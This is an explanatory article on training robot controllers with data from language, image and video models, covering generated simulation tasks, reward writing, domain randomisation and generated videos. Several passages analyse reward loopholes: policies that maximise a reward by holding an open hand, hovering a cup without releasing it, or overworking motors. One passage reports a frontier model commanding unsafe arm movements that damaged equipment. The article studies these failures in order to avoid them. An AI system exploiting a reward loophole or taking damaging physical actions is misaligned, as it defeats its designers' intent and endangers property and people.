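# Training robots on data made by generative models: how the loop is run and what can go wrong

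## What generative models can supply and what the robot still has to learn

Training robots on generated data means using large models of language, images and video to produce practice material, from which a smaller, faster controller learns to move a robot. The large models can invent tasks, build simulated rooms, render videos, choose what a real robot should try and label the recordings.

Roboticists call that controller a policy. It takes in camera images and joint readings, usually with an instruction such as "put the cup in the drawer", and outputs the next movement, often many times a second. This can be written as a = π(o, ℓ), where π is the policy, o is the images and joint readings at one moment, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the movement, for example a set of target joint angles. Engineers train π instead of writing it by hand, adjusting its parameters until the movements suit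 the task. There are two main ways to do this.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded attempts for the policy to copy. Many come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while a computer logs every camera frame and motor position. In a common form, training then minimises the sum of ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖², the squared difference between the policy's movement and the person's, over all recorded moments. The policy is weak in situations the demonstrations don't cover. If a cup slips a centimetre and no demonstration begins from there, the policy has nothing to copy. *Towards Generalist Robots* (Xian, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as one reason to look beyond human demonstrations.

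Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot attempts the task, a reward function (a formula or short program) scores how it is doing, and training shifts the policy towards movements that get a higher total. This takes many attempts, so most of it happens in simulators. It also needs a reward function that matches what its author intended. Xian and colleagues print one that GPT-4 wrote for grasping a broom. It gives 1 when the gripper is within a centimetre of the broom and the broom lies between the fingers, and otherwise a penalty that grows with distance. The function doesn't require the fingers to close, so a robot could get the maximum reward by holding an open hand around the handle.

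Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a period from roughly 2018 to 2021 when robotics groups used ready-made language and vision models to recognise objects and interpret requests, but left the movements to hand-engineered controllers. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers train a VLM on robot recordings so that it outputs movements. The resulting policy inherits a good deal of knowledge about objects such as cups and drawers from web data, but it still has to learn motor skills from robot data.

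### Why robot data are scarce

Model builders could gather books and web pages that people had already written for their own purposes. *Teach and Grow*, a 2026 paper on robot learning, points out that robotics had no such supply, because a record of movement, contact, failure and recovery does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, puts the text and images behind a large vision-language model at about 100,000 years of human reading and viewing, and the largest robot dataset reported by then at about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that the Open X-Embodiment collection, which pools robot recordings from many laboratories, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which models split their data) as a large language corpus.

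Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and collections have grown. *Being-H0.5* (2026) combines 14,000 hours (about 1.6 years) of manipulation data from 30 types of robot, some of it simulated. Single datasets are far smaller. *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 80 hours for Bridge and 365 for DROID, both widely used. Goldberg's remark that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away at current rates assumes that collection never speeds up. Nobody has established that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, either.

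The low yield per robot explains more than the totals do. For the RT-1 policy, researchers ran 13 robots for 17 months. *UniWAM* lists the public version of those recordings, called Fractal, at about 340 hours. That is about an hour and a half per robot per month, or somewhat more if the public set leaves some recordings out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that real attempts also use up equipment, energy and the time of people who supervise and put things back. A failed attempt may break the object or leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue from.

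Internet video cannot yet replace data recorded by robots, although Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage. A video of someone stacking cups contains no motor commands, and software cannot yet recover finger and object motion from it precisely enough. Goldberg favours putting robots to work on narrow jobs and saving what they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years of sorting parcels. Those recordings capture real physical contact, but they cover only jobs that robots already do commercially, which do not yet include tidying a kitchen.

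### The argument for generating data instead of movements

In May 2023, Xian and colleagues proposed an approach they called generative simulation. Many groups were then trying to use language models fairly directly to produce robot behaviour, by having them write control code or plan sub-tasks. Xian and colleagues judged that the results had hardly gone beyond picking things up and putting them down. In simulation, a robot can fail without breaking anything, and many copies can run at once. Yet policies trained in simulation had stayed narrow, partly because trial and error finds short movements more easily than long chores, and partly because there was no good way to multiply the tasks and scenes. A language model could help with both problems by dividing chores into short steps and writing new scenes.

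Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) built an initial version, *RoboGen*, and explained the reasoning behind it. General-purpose models learn from text and images that contain almost nothing about dynamics, motor effort or physical contact, so their training doesn't cover the joint torques needed to walk or to roll out dough. It does cover what objects are, what people do with them and which tasks are worth learning. The model should therefore supply that knowledge, while a physics simulator and a learning algorithm produce the movements.

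Both the generative model and the simulator can introduce errors. The model can choose sensible objects for a scene but put them in the wrong places. In the 2023 proposal, GPT-4 lays out a kitchen four metres square with sensible contents and describes a dustpan as hanging on the wall, but its coordinates put the dustpan at floor level, half a metre from the nearest wall. Goldberg's objection concerns the simulator. He argues that manipulation depends on tiny deformations and shifting friction that nobody can measure or model well, so an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance in the physical world the sim-to-real gap. Xian and colleagues respond by citing skills that did transfer from simulation, but their leading examples are humanoid walking and football, and Goldberg agrees that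 simulation works well for walking robots. His objection still applies to a task with a cup and a drawer until someone tests the policy on a real arm.

### How the premise stands in late 2026

The claim that general-purpose models cannot move robots has held up least well. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, chose every movement target for a simulated two-armed robot, and only conventional path-planning software was used to turn those targets into joint movements. The model completed 22.48% of 2,100 attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, though unlike those policies it also received a written description of each task. GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% through the same interface.

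But Astra struggled with precise contact, succeeding in 4% of attempts at the benchmark's precision tasks, while three trained policies succeeded in 17% to 20%. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four other frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, using a different simulator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.86 to 0.99 for following instructions but 0.39 to 0.47 for general manipulation, where the leading trained policies scored 0.63 to 0.66.

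Some of the shortfall comes from the software around the model. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) raised Astra's RoboDojo score from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, on a reduced set of 111 episodes, by improving what the model sees and how soon each motion stops for a new observation. With these changes, an episode cost at least $12.53. Control is also still slow. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboDojo episodes took 28 minutes on average, more than ten times as long as with a family of VLAs, and that some runs on a real robot took about 20 minutes.

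The case for a separate policy therefore rests less on gaps in generative models' knowledge than it did in 2023, and more on speed, price and touch. Their improved knowledge also makes them a new source of data. A frontier model is too slow for everyday control of a kitchen robot, but its slowness is tolerable when recording demonstrations. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) uses Astra to record episodes, then trains a faster policy on them.

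### One pass through the loop

The data-generation loop consists of proposing tasks, producing attempts, labelling them, training a policy and starting again. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes much the same cycle, which it calls a data flywheel, where current models are used to find the gaps that the next data should fill.

Given a list or photograph of what is in a kitchen, a language or vision-language model can propose a task such as "put the cup in the drawer" and split it into steps: open the drawer, grasp the cup, lower it in, let go, and push the drawer shut. A person or a second model with written rules should then check the proposal and reject it if the cup is full of hot coffee. After this planning and checking, the robot still has not learned how to perform any of the steps.

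When the robot attempts the task in a simulator, the generative model supplies the objects, their starting positions and their sizes, so that the drawer is big enough for the cup. *RoboGen*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the same instruction about size for a book and a drawer. A physics engine computes what happens when fingers meet the handle. The robot still has to learn how hard to squeeze, which side to approach from and how to withdraw its hand without disturbing anything. Zhou and colleagues show what can happen when it lacks these skills. The list of steps was not the difficulty in their simulated cup-to-drawer task, in which Astra drove a humanoid's hand. The robot gripped the cup in a posture that made it awkward to put down, and the hand then knocked the open drawer back towards its closed position.

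The recordings then need labels. A VLM can write an instruction for each stretch of movement and act as success judge, deciding from the images whether the cup ended up in the drawer. The robot recordings in *Being-H0.5* contain 45.7 billion visual tokens and only 30 million text tokens, which leaves plenty of room for such labels. But labeling is easy to get wrong, since closed fingers do not establish a secure grip, as Gao and colleagues note. If the VLM marks a recording as successful when the cup is resting on the drawer's edge, the policy will learn to leave cups there.

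The robot acquires the skill only in training. The policy learns from the accepted episodes, often mixed with real ones (co-training), until it can turn an image of this kitchen into a movement without needing a frontier model to compute it. People then test the policy on real cups and drawers. If it fails on drawers with recessed handles and someone notices the pattern, the proposing model can supply more drawers like these in the next round.

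### Four routes to the attempts

Projects differ most in the middle step. In simulation, a model writes the task, scene and reward, and a physics engine runs them. With generated video, a video model renders the robot doing the task, and a second model infers which movements would have produced those images. A frontier model can also control a robot arm directly while the system records the attempt. Or a model can choose tasks for robots in a real building, and the robots attempt them with the skills they already have.

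| Route | What it costs | What it gets wrong | What it can endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computing time; people to check scenes and rewards | Friction, deformation and contact | Nothing while it runs; the first real trials of the policy carry the risk |
| Generated video | Computing time; real recordings to fit the models to the robot | Objects that change shape or merge; inferred movements that would not work on the robot | As with simulation |
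| Frontier model drives a real arm | Tens of minutes for an episode, sometimes over 100, plus API fees (Kim and colleagues) | Tight fits, insertions and other precise contact | The arm and whatever is near it |
| Robots choose tasks in real buildings | Robots, repairs, and people to supervise and reset | Many failed or repetitive attempts; doubtful labels | People, property and privacy |

The danger in the third row has already occurred in practice. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real hardware after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The first two routes postpone this risk until testing, when a policy trained only on simulated or rendered cups handles a real one for the first time. Testers should expect the policy to be wrong about how the cup feels.

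## Generating tasks, scenes and rewards in a simulator

Wang and colleagues designed RoboGen to train a skill starting from the name of a household object, with very little human work. In one of their examples, the object is a microwave and the skill is heating a bowl of soup. The steps in this example show which decisions a language model makes and where errors enter.

### From a microwave to a bowl of soup

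To vary the tasks, RoboGen begins by drawing an object at random from a list of household items such as ovens, laptops and dishwashers. If it draws a microwave, it sends GPT-4 a list of the microwave's parts and the joints that connect them, such as the door hinge and the joint that turns the timer knob. These labels come from PartNet-Mobility, the dataset that also supplies the 3D model of the microwave. The prompt includes one worked example, for an oven.

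GPT-4 generates several tasks, such as heating up a bowl of soup, for which the arm has to put the bowl inside, close the door and set the timer. The output also lists the extra object needed (the soup) and the parts the robot has to move (the door and the knob). Wang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, between 0.8 and 1.0 at this stage to get variety, and at 0.3 or below for all later stages.

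Next the software looks for a bowl of soup in Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D objects, and takes the ten whose text descriptions are closest to the request. Because many of these descriptions are wrong, a vision-language model writes a caption for a picture of each candidate, and GPT-4 decides from the caption whether the object suits the task. GPT-4 also requests a few objects that the task doesn't need, so that the scene looks more like a real room.

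Objects from such collections seldom have realistic dimensions, so a bowl may be larger than the microwave when the scene loads. GPT-4 sets the sizes, the starting angle of the door and the position of everything in the scene. If two objects overlap, the software pushes them apart. In a test on seven tasks, pictures of the objects matched their descriptions much less closely without the size step. Xian and colleagues had suggested a further check: render the finished scene and ask a model whether it looks plausible.

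GPT-4 then splits the task into steps and picks a learning method for each:

- Motion planning computes a path that avoids collisions. It suits steps such as moving the arm to the microwave door.
- Reinforcement learning suits steps with continuous contact, such as turning a knob.
- Gradient-based optimisation calculates how small changes to a movement would alter the result. RoboGen uses it for soft materials such as dough.

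The soup task in RoboGen's list has seven steps, four assigned to motion planning and three to reinforcement learning. The choice of method greatly affects whether a task succeeds. When Wang and colleagues allowed only reinforcement learning on 12 tasks involving hinged or sliding parts, most of the tasks failed completely.

For each reinforcement-learning step, RoboGen has GPT-4 write a reward function, using three examples and a list of commands that read positions and joint angles from the simulator. Training runs for a million simulated time steps. RoboGen repeats each step eight times, keeps the end state with the highest reward and starts the next step from there.

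A reinforcement-learning step usually takes two to three hours on eight processor threads, and an average task takes four to five hours. A machine with 32 cores can run eight tasks at once, so 155 tasks would take about 87 hours (155 × 4.5 / 8), or a little under four days.

Two simplifications limit the results. The simulated arm has a suction cup, which avoids most of the difficulty of gripping with fingers. The policies trained by reinforcement learning rely on exact object positions from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. To get a policy that works from camera images, an engineer would have to render the successful runs and use them as demonstrations.

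### How much of the output is usable

Wang and colleagues inspected 155 generated manipulation tasks and found errors in 19 of them, 13 in the scenes and 6 in the training signals. The following counts group their listed errors by cause.

| Cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the object cannot move as the task requires | 9 | A kettle whose lid does not come off |
| Two objects do not fit together precisely enough | 2 | Staples that are the wrong size for the stapler |
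| The model misread a joint angle when setting up the scene | 2 | A window that is already open when the task is to open it |
| The reward is broken or describes the wrong behaviour | 6 | A reward for washing hands that gets the back-and-forth motion wrong |

That leaves 136 sound tasks out of 155, or 87.7%. Wang and colleagues separately measured how often training succeeded on tasks with correct training signals. Over 69 tasks, the average success rate was 0.774, with a person judging each result from video. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall yield:

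136/155 × 0.774 ≈ 0.68

So about 68% of single training runs on newly proposed tasks should produce the intended skill. This assumes that tasks with a sound scene and reward are, on average, as hard to learn as the tasks in the second test.

The assumption is doubtful. Many of the scene failures occurred in long chores such as making coffee, while the manipulation tasks in the second test were nearly all short jobs of two to four steps. "Unfold Chair" and "Open Window Halfway" appear in both the list of failures and the list of training results. The 69 tasks also include some with walking robots and some with dough, and neither kind was among the 155. Using only the 50 manipulation tasks, where the success rate was 0.745, lowers the estimate to 65%.

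Repeating the training helps a good deal. Of those 50 manipulation tasks, 49 succeeded at least once, including opening the microwave door, which worked in only a quarter of runs. But someone still has to pick out the successful run, and Wang and colleagues say that checking skills at large scale is an unsolved problem in their system.

These figures come from GPT-4, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But even if a better model removed all six reward errors and both misread joint angles, eleven faulty tasks would remain, and the overall yield would rise only from 68% to about 72%. Better 3D objects and more reliable training would bring larger gains. A simple precaution is to check which lids, trays and doors in the object library can move before asking a model for tasks that use them.

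### Rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

In one of the six reward failures, the task was to fold a chair, but GPT-4 wrote a reward that encouraged the robot to unfold it. The simulator describes the chair's state as a joint angle. The angle alone doesn't show which end of the range means "folded", and GPT-4 guessed wrong. When the task was to unfold the chair, its reward encouraged folding.

Khan, Waheed and Moon (2025) point out in their review, *Foundation Model Driven Robotics*, that language models have no inherent understanding of metric quantities. GPT-4 can describe folding a chair in words, but the fold has to be expressed in the reward as a target angle.

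This kind of error is hard to spot in a training log because the reward rises normally and the program reports no fault. If the resulting episodes keep the label "fold the chair", a policy trained on them will learn to unfold chairs when asked to fold them. Wang and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model to work out which angle corresponds to which state. An engineer could do this once for each object by rendering it at both ends of every joint's range and storing the labels.

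A reward can also point in the right direction and still leave a loophole. Take the task of putting a cup in a drawer, with this invented reward for each time step:

r = h + e^(−5d)

Here h is 1 while the robot is holding the cup and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance in metres from the cup to the centre of the drawer. Both terms look sensible, because the robot must hold the cup to carry it and the second term grows as the cup gets closer to the drawer.

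Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the cup reaches the open drawer at step 50. If the robot sets the cup down at the centre and lets go, it earns 1 point for each remaining step, or 50 in total. If it holds the cup five centimetres above the centre, it earns 1 + e^(−0.25), or about 1.78 points per step, for a total of about 89. Training will therefore favour a robot that holds the cup over the drawer and never lets go.

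A 10-point bonus for finishing wouldn't change this, because the bonus would have to exceed the 39-point gap between the two totals. It is safer to write a separate success test, such as "the cup is inside the drawer and the fingers are open", and to watch some of the highest-reward runs. RoboGen carries the highest-reward runs forward to the next step, so if the reward has a loophole, the selection favours runs that exploit it.

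The way the terms are combined also matters. In DrEureka, a later project described below, GPT-4 wrote a reward for a four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The reward multiplied a speed term, e^(−|v − 2|), where v is the robot's forward speed, by four other terms, for height, posture, joint limits and smoothness. A robot standing still could score 1 on each of those four, but its speed term would be e^(−2), or 0.135, so its total would be 0.135 out of 1. If GPT-4 had added the five terms instead, the same robot would have scored 4.135 out of 5.

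### Writing, testing and rewriting a reward

RoboGen mostly uses the first reward that GPT-4 writes. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 revise its rewards based on training results. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do. It then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one in simulation and scores the results with a separate success measure.

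The best reward goes back to GPT-4 with a report on how the success measure and each term of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 can use the report to identify, for instance, a term that never changed and should be rescaled or replaced. It then writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task, training up to 400 policies per task.

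The method's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' human designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 types of robot. The comparison was fairly demanding because the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. When the reports contained only the success score, without the values of the individual reward terms, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 rewards at once worked less well than writing 16 and then revising the best.

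In an example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for turning an object to a target orientation with a robot hand. Its first draft included the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object as a positive term, so the hand could earn more reward by keeping its fingers away. A later version fixed this by making the term shrink as the distance grew.

The later version also contains a new penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the rotation speed ω passes 0.5, it subtracts 0.2 × e^(−5(ω − 0.5)) from the reward. As printed, this penalty is greatest just above the limit and shrinks as the object speeds up, falling from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A hand that is turning the object too fast can therefore reduce its penalty by turning it even faster. The search keeps whichever reward leads to the best success score and does not check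 that each term does what its name suggests.

The success measure is therefore the most important part, and Eureka needs a person to supply it. A task that a language model has just invented has no such measure. Ma and colleagues also note that a given measure may not match what people want. They instead had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running style, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred the resulting gait, although it was a little slower. A model could also score the task from video, but such models make errors too.

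### Multiplying a few human demonstrations

If a person can demonstrate a task, the robot can learn it without a reward, and a simulator can generate many more demonstrations from a few. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks.

The method relies on the observation that people grasp a mug in much the same way wherever it stands. For most tasks, one person records ten demonstrations by teleoperation. The software cuts each recording into segments that each focus on a single object. For the cup and drawer, the segments might be pulling the handle, grasping the cup and lowering it into the drawer.

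To create a new demonstration, the software places the objects somewhere else and moves each segment along with its object. Let O be the original position and orientation of the cup, O′ its new position and orientation, and C the hand's pose at one moment in the recording, all written as 4 × 4 matrices. The new hand pose is

C′ = O′ O⁻¹ C

The product O⁻¹C is the hand's position relative to the cup, and multiplying by O′ applies the same relative position to the cup's new location. If the cup moves 20 centimetres to the left, so does the whole grasping movement. The software connects the segments with a straight-line movement, runs the result in the simulator, and saves the attempt only if the task succeeds.

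Policies trained on the ten original demonstrations of a needle-threading task succeeded 19.3% of the time, while those trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations succeeded 98.0% of the time. For a three-piece assembly task, the success rate rose from 1.3% to 82.0%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from several checks during training.

When the objects could start in a much wider range of places, the success rate fell to 38.0% on needle threading and 13.3% on the assembly task. Discarding failed attempts may contribute to this. If the adapted movements fail more often near the edge of the table, fewer examples from that area end up in the dataset. Plotting the starting positions of the saved episodes would reveal such gaps.

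Mandlekar and colleagues also compared 200 demonstrations generated from ten human ones with 200 recorded by people. The two sets produced policies of similar quality. Increasing the generated set from 200 to 1,000 and then to 5,000 brought diminishing improvements, and starting from more human demonstrations made little difference.

The method has narrower uses than RoboGen. Someone must list the task's steps in order and be able to perform them. The software must also know where each object is when a segment begins, which is easy in a simulator and harder in the real world. But the way the hand touches the object comes from a person's successful demonstration, so no loophole in a reward can distort it.

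### Carrying a policy over to a real robot

The usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap is domain randomisation, in which the simulator repeatedly picks new values for properties such as friction, weight and motor strength from a chosen range during training. A robot that has practised on slippery and sticky floors is more likely to cope with a real floor whose friction nobody has measured.

Ranges that are too narrow may not cover real-world conditions, while ranges that are too wide may prevent the policy from learning, or teach it to use excessive force everywhere because some of the simulated floors require it. Engineers normally choose the ranges by trial and error. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4 to choose them, in three stages.

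First, GPT-4 writes a reward using the Eureka method, with added safety instructions. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the prompt specifies smooth leg movements and a steady torso about 34 centimetres above the ground. Without such instructions, the search tends to favour rewards that overwork the motors, because overworking them in simulation can raise the score without penalty.

Next, the system alters one physical value at a time, such as friction, and records the lowest and highest settings at which the resulting policy still performs well. GPT-4 then receives these limits, chooses narrower ranges and explains why. In one example, the robot could handle friction values from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles and grass. It kept the bounciness of the ground in the lower half of its range because running doesn't involve much bouncing.

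Ma and colleagues generated 16 sets of ranges, trained policies with each set and tested all the policies on a real robot on a five-metre track. The target speed was 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Physics during training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instructions | Fixed | 0.00 |
| With safety instructions | Fixed | 1.21 |
| With safety instructions | Randomised over everything the first policy survived | 1.43 |
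| With safety instructions | Ranges chosen by GPT-4 within those limits | 1.66 (average) |
| With safety instructions | Ranges chosen by GPT-4 without the limits | 0.09 |
| Written by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instructions alone took the robot from not walking to walking at 1.21 metres per second. Randomising the physics added another 0.45. The evidence that GPT-4's ranges are better than the full limits is weaker, because results with both varied widely from trial to trial.

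In the fifth row, GPT-4 had to guess the ranges without knowing which values the policy could tolerate. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. Anyone using a language model for this step should give it tested limits and secure the robot before the first trial.

Ma and colleagues also had no way to pick the best policy without trying them on the robot, because each was trained under different physics and their simulated scores are not comparable. The policy trained with the best set of ranges reached 1.83 metres per second, but finding it would require real trials of all 16. People wrote the safety instructions, including the height of the torso, although Ma and colleagues describe the process as free of human supervision.

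### What simulators still get wrong

In a second experiment, the same group trained a robot hand to rotate a cube. In 20 seconds, the best policy turned it 9.39 radians (about one and a half turns), compared with 3.24 for a policy based on human design. But the policies from all 16 sets of ranges averaged 4.67 radians and held the cube for an average of 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. Because the simulator produced extreme readings for the cube's rotation speed, Ma and colleagues asked for a rotation of just 0.25 radians per second.

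They then trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator could only represent the ball as rigid, while the real one was soft and bouncy. They added a sentence about this mismatch to GPT-4's prompt so that it could choose its ranges accordingly. The real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation, but it was loosely strapped to a support, while the simulated one faced random disturbances. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the real robot kept going for more than four minutes.

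Randomisation can therefore make up for physics that a simulator doesn't model, at least for a walking robot that can correct its balance with the next step. A robot placing a glass may not be able to correct a mistake. The walking robot and the hand in these tests also relied on readings from their own bodies, such as joint angles, rather than on a camera, so the results don't show whether a policy trained on rendered images would recognise a real cup under kitchen lighting.

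RoboGen's successes call for even more caution, because Wang and colleagues measured them entirely in simulation. One task requires a legged robot to jump higher than five metres, and the robot succeeded in every run, though real walking robots can't jump nearly that high. Such a result suggests that the simulated motors are too strong or that the reward penalises effort too little, and engineers should look for similar feats before using any of the data.

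More recent work tends to combine simulation with other sources of data. Psiris and colleagues describe a phase of research, beginning in 2024, in which groups train on a mix of simulated and real data from several kinds of sensor. In 2026 they still list weak physical grounding among the main problems of general-purpose models in robotics, so better language models have not removed the need for real trials.

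The difficult cases to simulate are soft or inflated objects, objects spun quickly in the hand, and parts that must fit together closely, such as staples in a stapler. Goldberg's objection about tiny errors in friction and deformation applies most strongly to these cases. In the cup-and-drawer task, a simulator can provide plenty of practice at reaching for the handle and carrying the cup. Real recordings are most useful for gripping the cup and handling a drawer that sticks.

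## Generating robot videos and recovering the movements in them

Video models learn from internet footage, which shows far more cups, drawers and kitchens than any library of 3D objects contains. Given a photograph of a real kitchen, they can generate a realistically lit video of a robot putting a cup in the drawer, without anyone building the scene in 3D. But the video doesn't come with a record of the robot's movements for a policy to copy, so a second model has to infer them.

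Roboticists call a video model a world model when they use it to predict what will happen next in a scene. *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "neural trajectory" for a generated video together with the movements inferred from it.

### From a photograph to a training episode

DreamGen takes an existing video model, usually WAN2.1, and trains it further on teleoperated recordings of the target robot. This teaches the model what the robot looks like and how its joints bend. Jang and colleagues use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so that the model keeps more of its general knowledge.

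In tests on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, GPT-4o judged that none of the videos from the unadapted WAN2.1 followed the instruction, compared with 77.1% after this adaptation. The scoring instructions for unadapted models begin with a check for human hands in place of robot arms, which suggests that some of the unadapted videos had this error.

Next, a person arranges the objects, photographs the scene and writes an instruction. The adapted model generates a video that begins from the photograph. Another model infers the movements from the video, and a policy then trains on the images, the instruction and the inferred movements. A video contains no joint readings, so Jang and colleagues fill the policy's input for them with zeros. When they mix generated and real episodes, they draw equally from both.

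### Two ways to infer the movements

An inverse dynamics model takes two frames of a video and outputs the movements that lead from one to the other:

(â_t, …, â_{t+H}) = g(o_t, o_{t+H})

Here o_t and o_{t+H} are the two frames, g is the model, and each â is an inferred movement. Engineers train g on real recordings, where they know the true motor commands. To label a generated video, the software applies g to one pair of frames, moves forward one step, and repeats.

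The model is least reliable on movements unlike those in its training data. DreamGen normally trains it on the same recordings as the video model, so a model that has only learned from picking up and putting down may have to label videos of pouring or ironing. A single camera also gives little information about how far objects are from it, and fingers around a cup can look the same whether the grip is light or firm.

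*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) measured this error separately by applying an inverse dynamics model to real videos of nine tasks and replaying the inferred movements on a real robot. The robot succeeded 90% of the time, so with that model about one episode in ten would fail even if the video were perfect. The paper concludes that failures on generated videos must come from the videos. However, *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inverse dynamics model may also fail because a generated video shows an unfamiliar movement or a deformed arm, and tests on real videos don't include deformed arms. The 90% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the success rate the model would allow on generated videos. Still, when Jang and colleagues replayed inferred movements in a simulator, they found that poor videos caused most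 of the problems.

A latent action model can be trained on any video because it does not need motor commands. One part compares a frame with another from a second later and compresses the difference into a short code, called a latent action. Another part must rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code has to capture what changed. Jang and colleagues trained theirs on 5,721 hours of footage, including more than 2,000 hours filmed by people wearing cameras.

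But the code describes changes in the picture, which can come from a moving shadow as well as a moving hand. A robot also can't execute the code directly, so the policy needs real recordings as well to learn which motor commands go with which codes. When Jang and colleagues mixed generated demonstrations with existing ones in RoboCasa, the two methods brought similar gains. The researchers used inverse dynamics for their other experiments because it lets a policy train on generated episodes alone.

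### What a humanoid learned from generated videos

For their main test, Jang and colleagues adapted the video model to 2,884 recordings of a Fourier GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They then used it to generate videos of 14 behaviours missing from the recordings, such as pouring water, opening a laptop and using a vacuum cleaner. They produced 50 neural trajectories for each behaviour and trained a policy on these alone. On the real robot, this policy scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same kind of policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings.

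The average score for pressing a keyboard rose from 0% to 90%, but for lighting a candle it rose only from 10% to 15%. These averages include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robot completed the task. Picking up the bottle earned half the marks for pouring water, and bringing the lighter to the candle earned full marks for lighting it. With ten attempts per task, the 10% score for closing a lunchbox could mean that the robot closed it once or that it touched the lid twice.

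Jang and colleagues also took photographs in ten new environments and used them as the first frames of generated videos, without recording any demonstrations there. On 13 tasks, about half of them variations on pick-and-place, the average score rose from 0% to 28.5%.

In both tests the comparison policy had no training data for the new tasks, so the results show that generated episodes are better than none. Other experiments in the same paper allow a rough comparison with real episodes. On four humanoid tasks, including hammering and folding, a policy trained on 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task scored 37%. Adding 300 neural trajectories per task raised this to about 46%, while using 100 real demonstrations instead raised it to 69%. The gain from the generated episodes was therefore a little under a third of the gain from using more real demonstrations.

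Generated episodes were a poorer substitute for demonstrations in RoboCasa. With 720 demonstrations, the policy succeeded 17.4% of the time, and adding 240,000 generated episodes raised this to 23.3%. With 2,400 demonstrations and no generated episodes, it reached 32.1%. Generating the 240,000 episodes took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per episode. Success rose with the logarithm of the number of generated episodes, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that number by the same factor. At these rates, the method is most useful for places and behaviours where demonstrations are hard to record.

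### Why a convincing video can be bad training data

Suppose a generated video shows a cup rising from the table although the robot's fingers have closed a centimetre short of it. The inverse dynamics model may infer perfectly that the hand closed in empty air and then lifted. A policy trained on this episode will learn to stop a centimetre short of the cup, so it will fail to pick up a real one. A more accurate inverse dynamics model wouldn't help, because the error is in the video.

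*WorldPhy* (2026) lists other faults of this kind, including objects that move before the robot reaches them and objects that keep following the gripper across a gap after it lets go. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), the instructions for a model that judges generated videos warn of objects that jump to their goal, vanish and reappear in the right place, or carry on towards the goal while the gripper pulls away. If the object is a drawer, the last frame shows it shut, and a judge that looked only at that frame would call the attempt a success.

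A duplicated object causes a different problem by making the instruction ambiguous. If the instruction is "pick up the cup" and the images show two cups, the robot moves to one of them for no reason that the policy could learn.

Yang and colleagues collected 761 videos from five video models and had two people label each one for five kinds of fault:

- an object moves without plausible contact;
- an object duplicates, appears from nowhere or vanishes;
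- something passes through a solid surface;
- a rigid part of the robot bends or stretches;
- a rigid object changes shape.

In 95 of the videos, or one in eight, a different robot arm or a human hand performed the task. An inverse dynamics model trained on the intended robot cannot reliably label these videos.

An obvious safeguard is to have a vision-language model check the videos for faults. Yang and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a faulty video a higher fault score than a sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 4 Argon, the best general-purpose model they tested, averaged 0.828 when given sampled frames. Their own system, which adds object tracking and 3D geometry, averaged 0.894. The general-purpose models fell furthest behind on brief geometric errors, such as an object passing through a surface.

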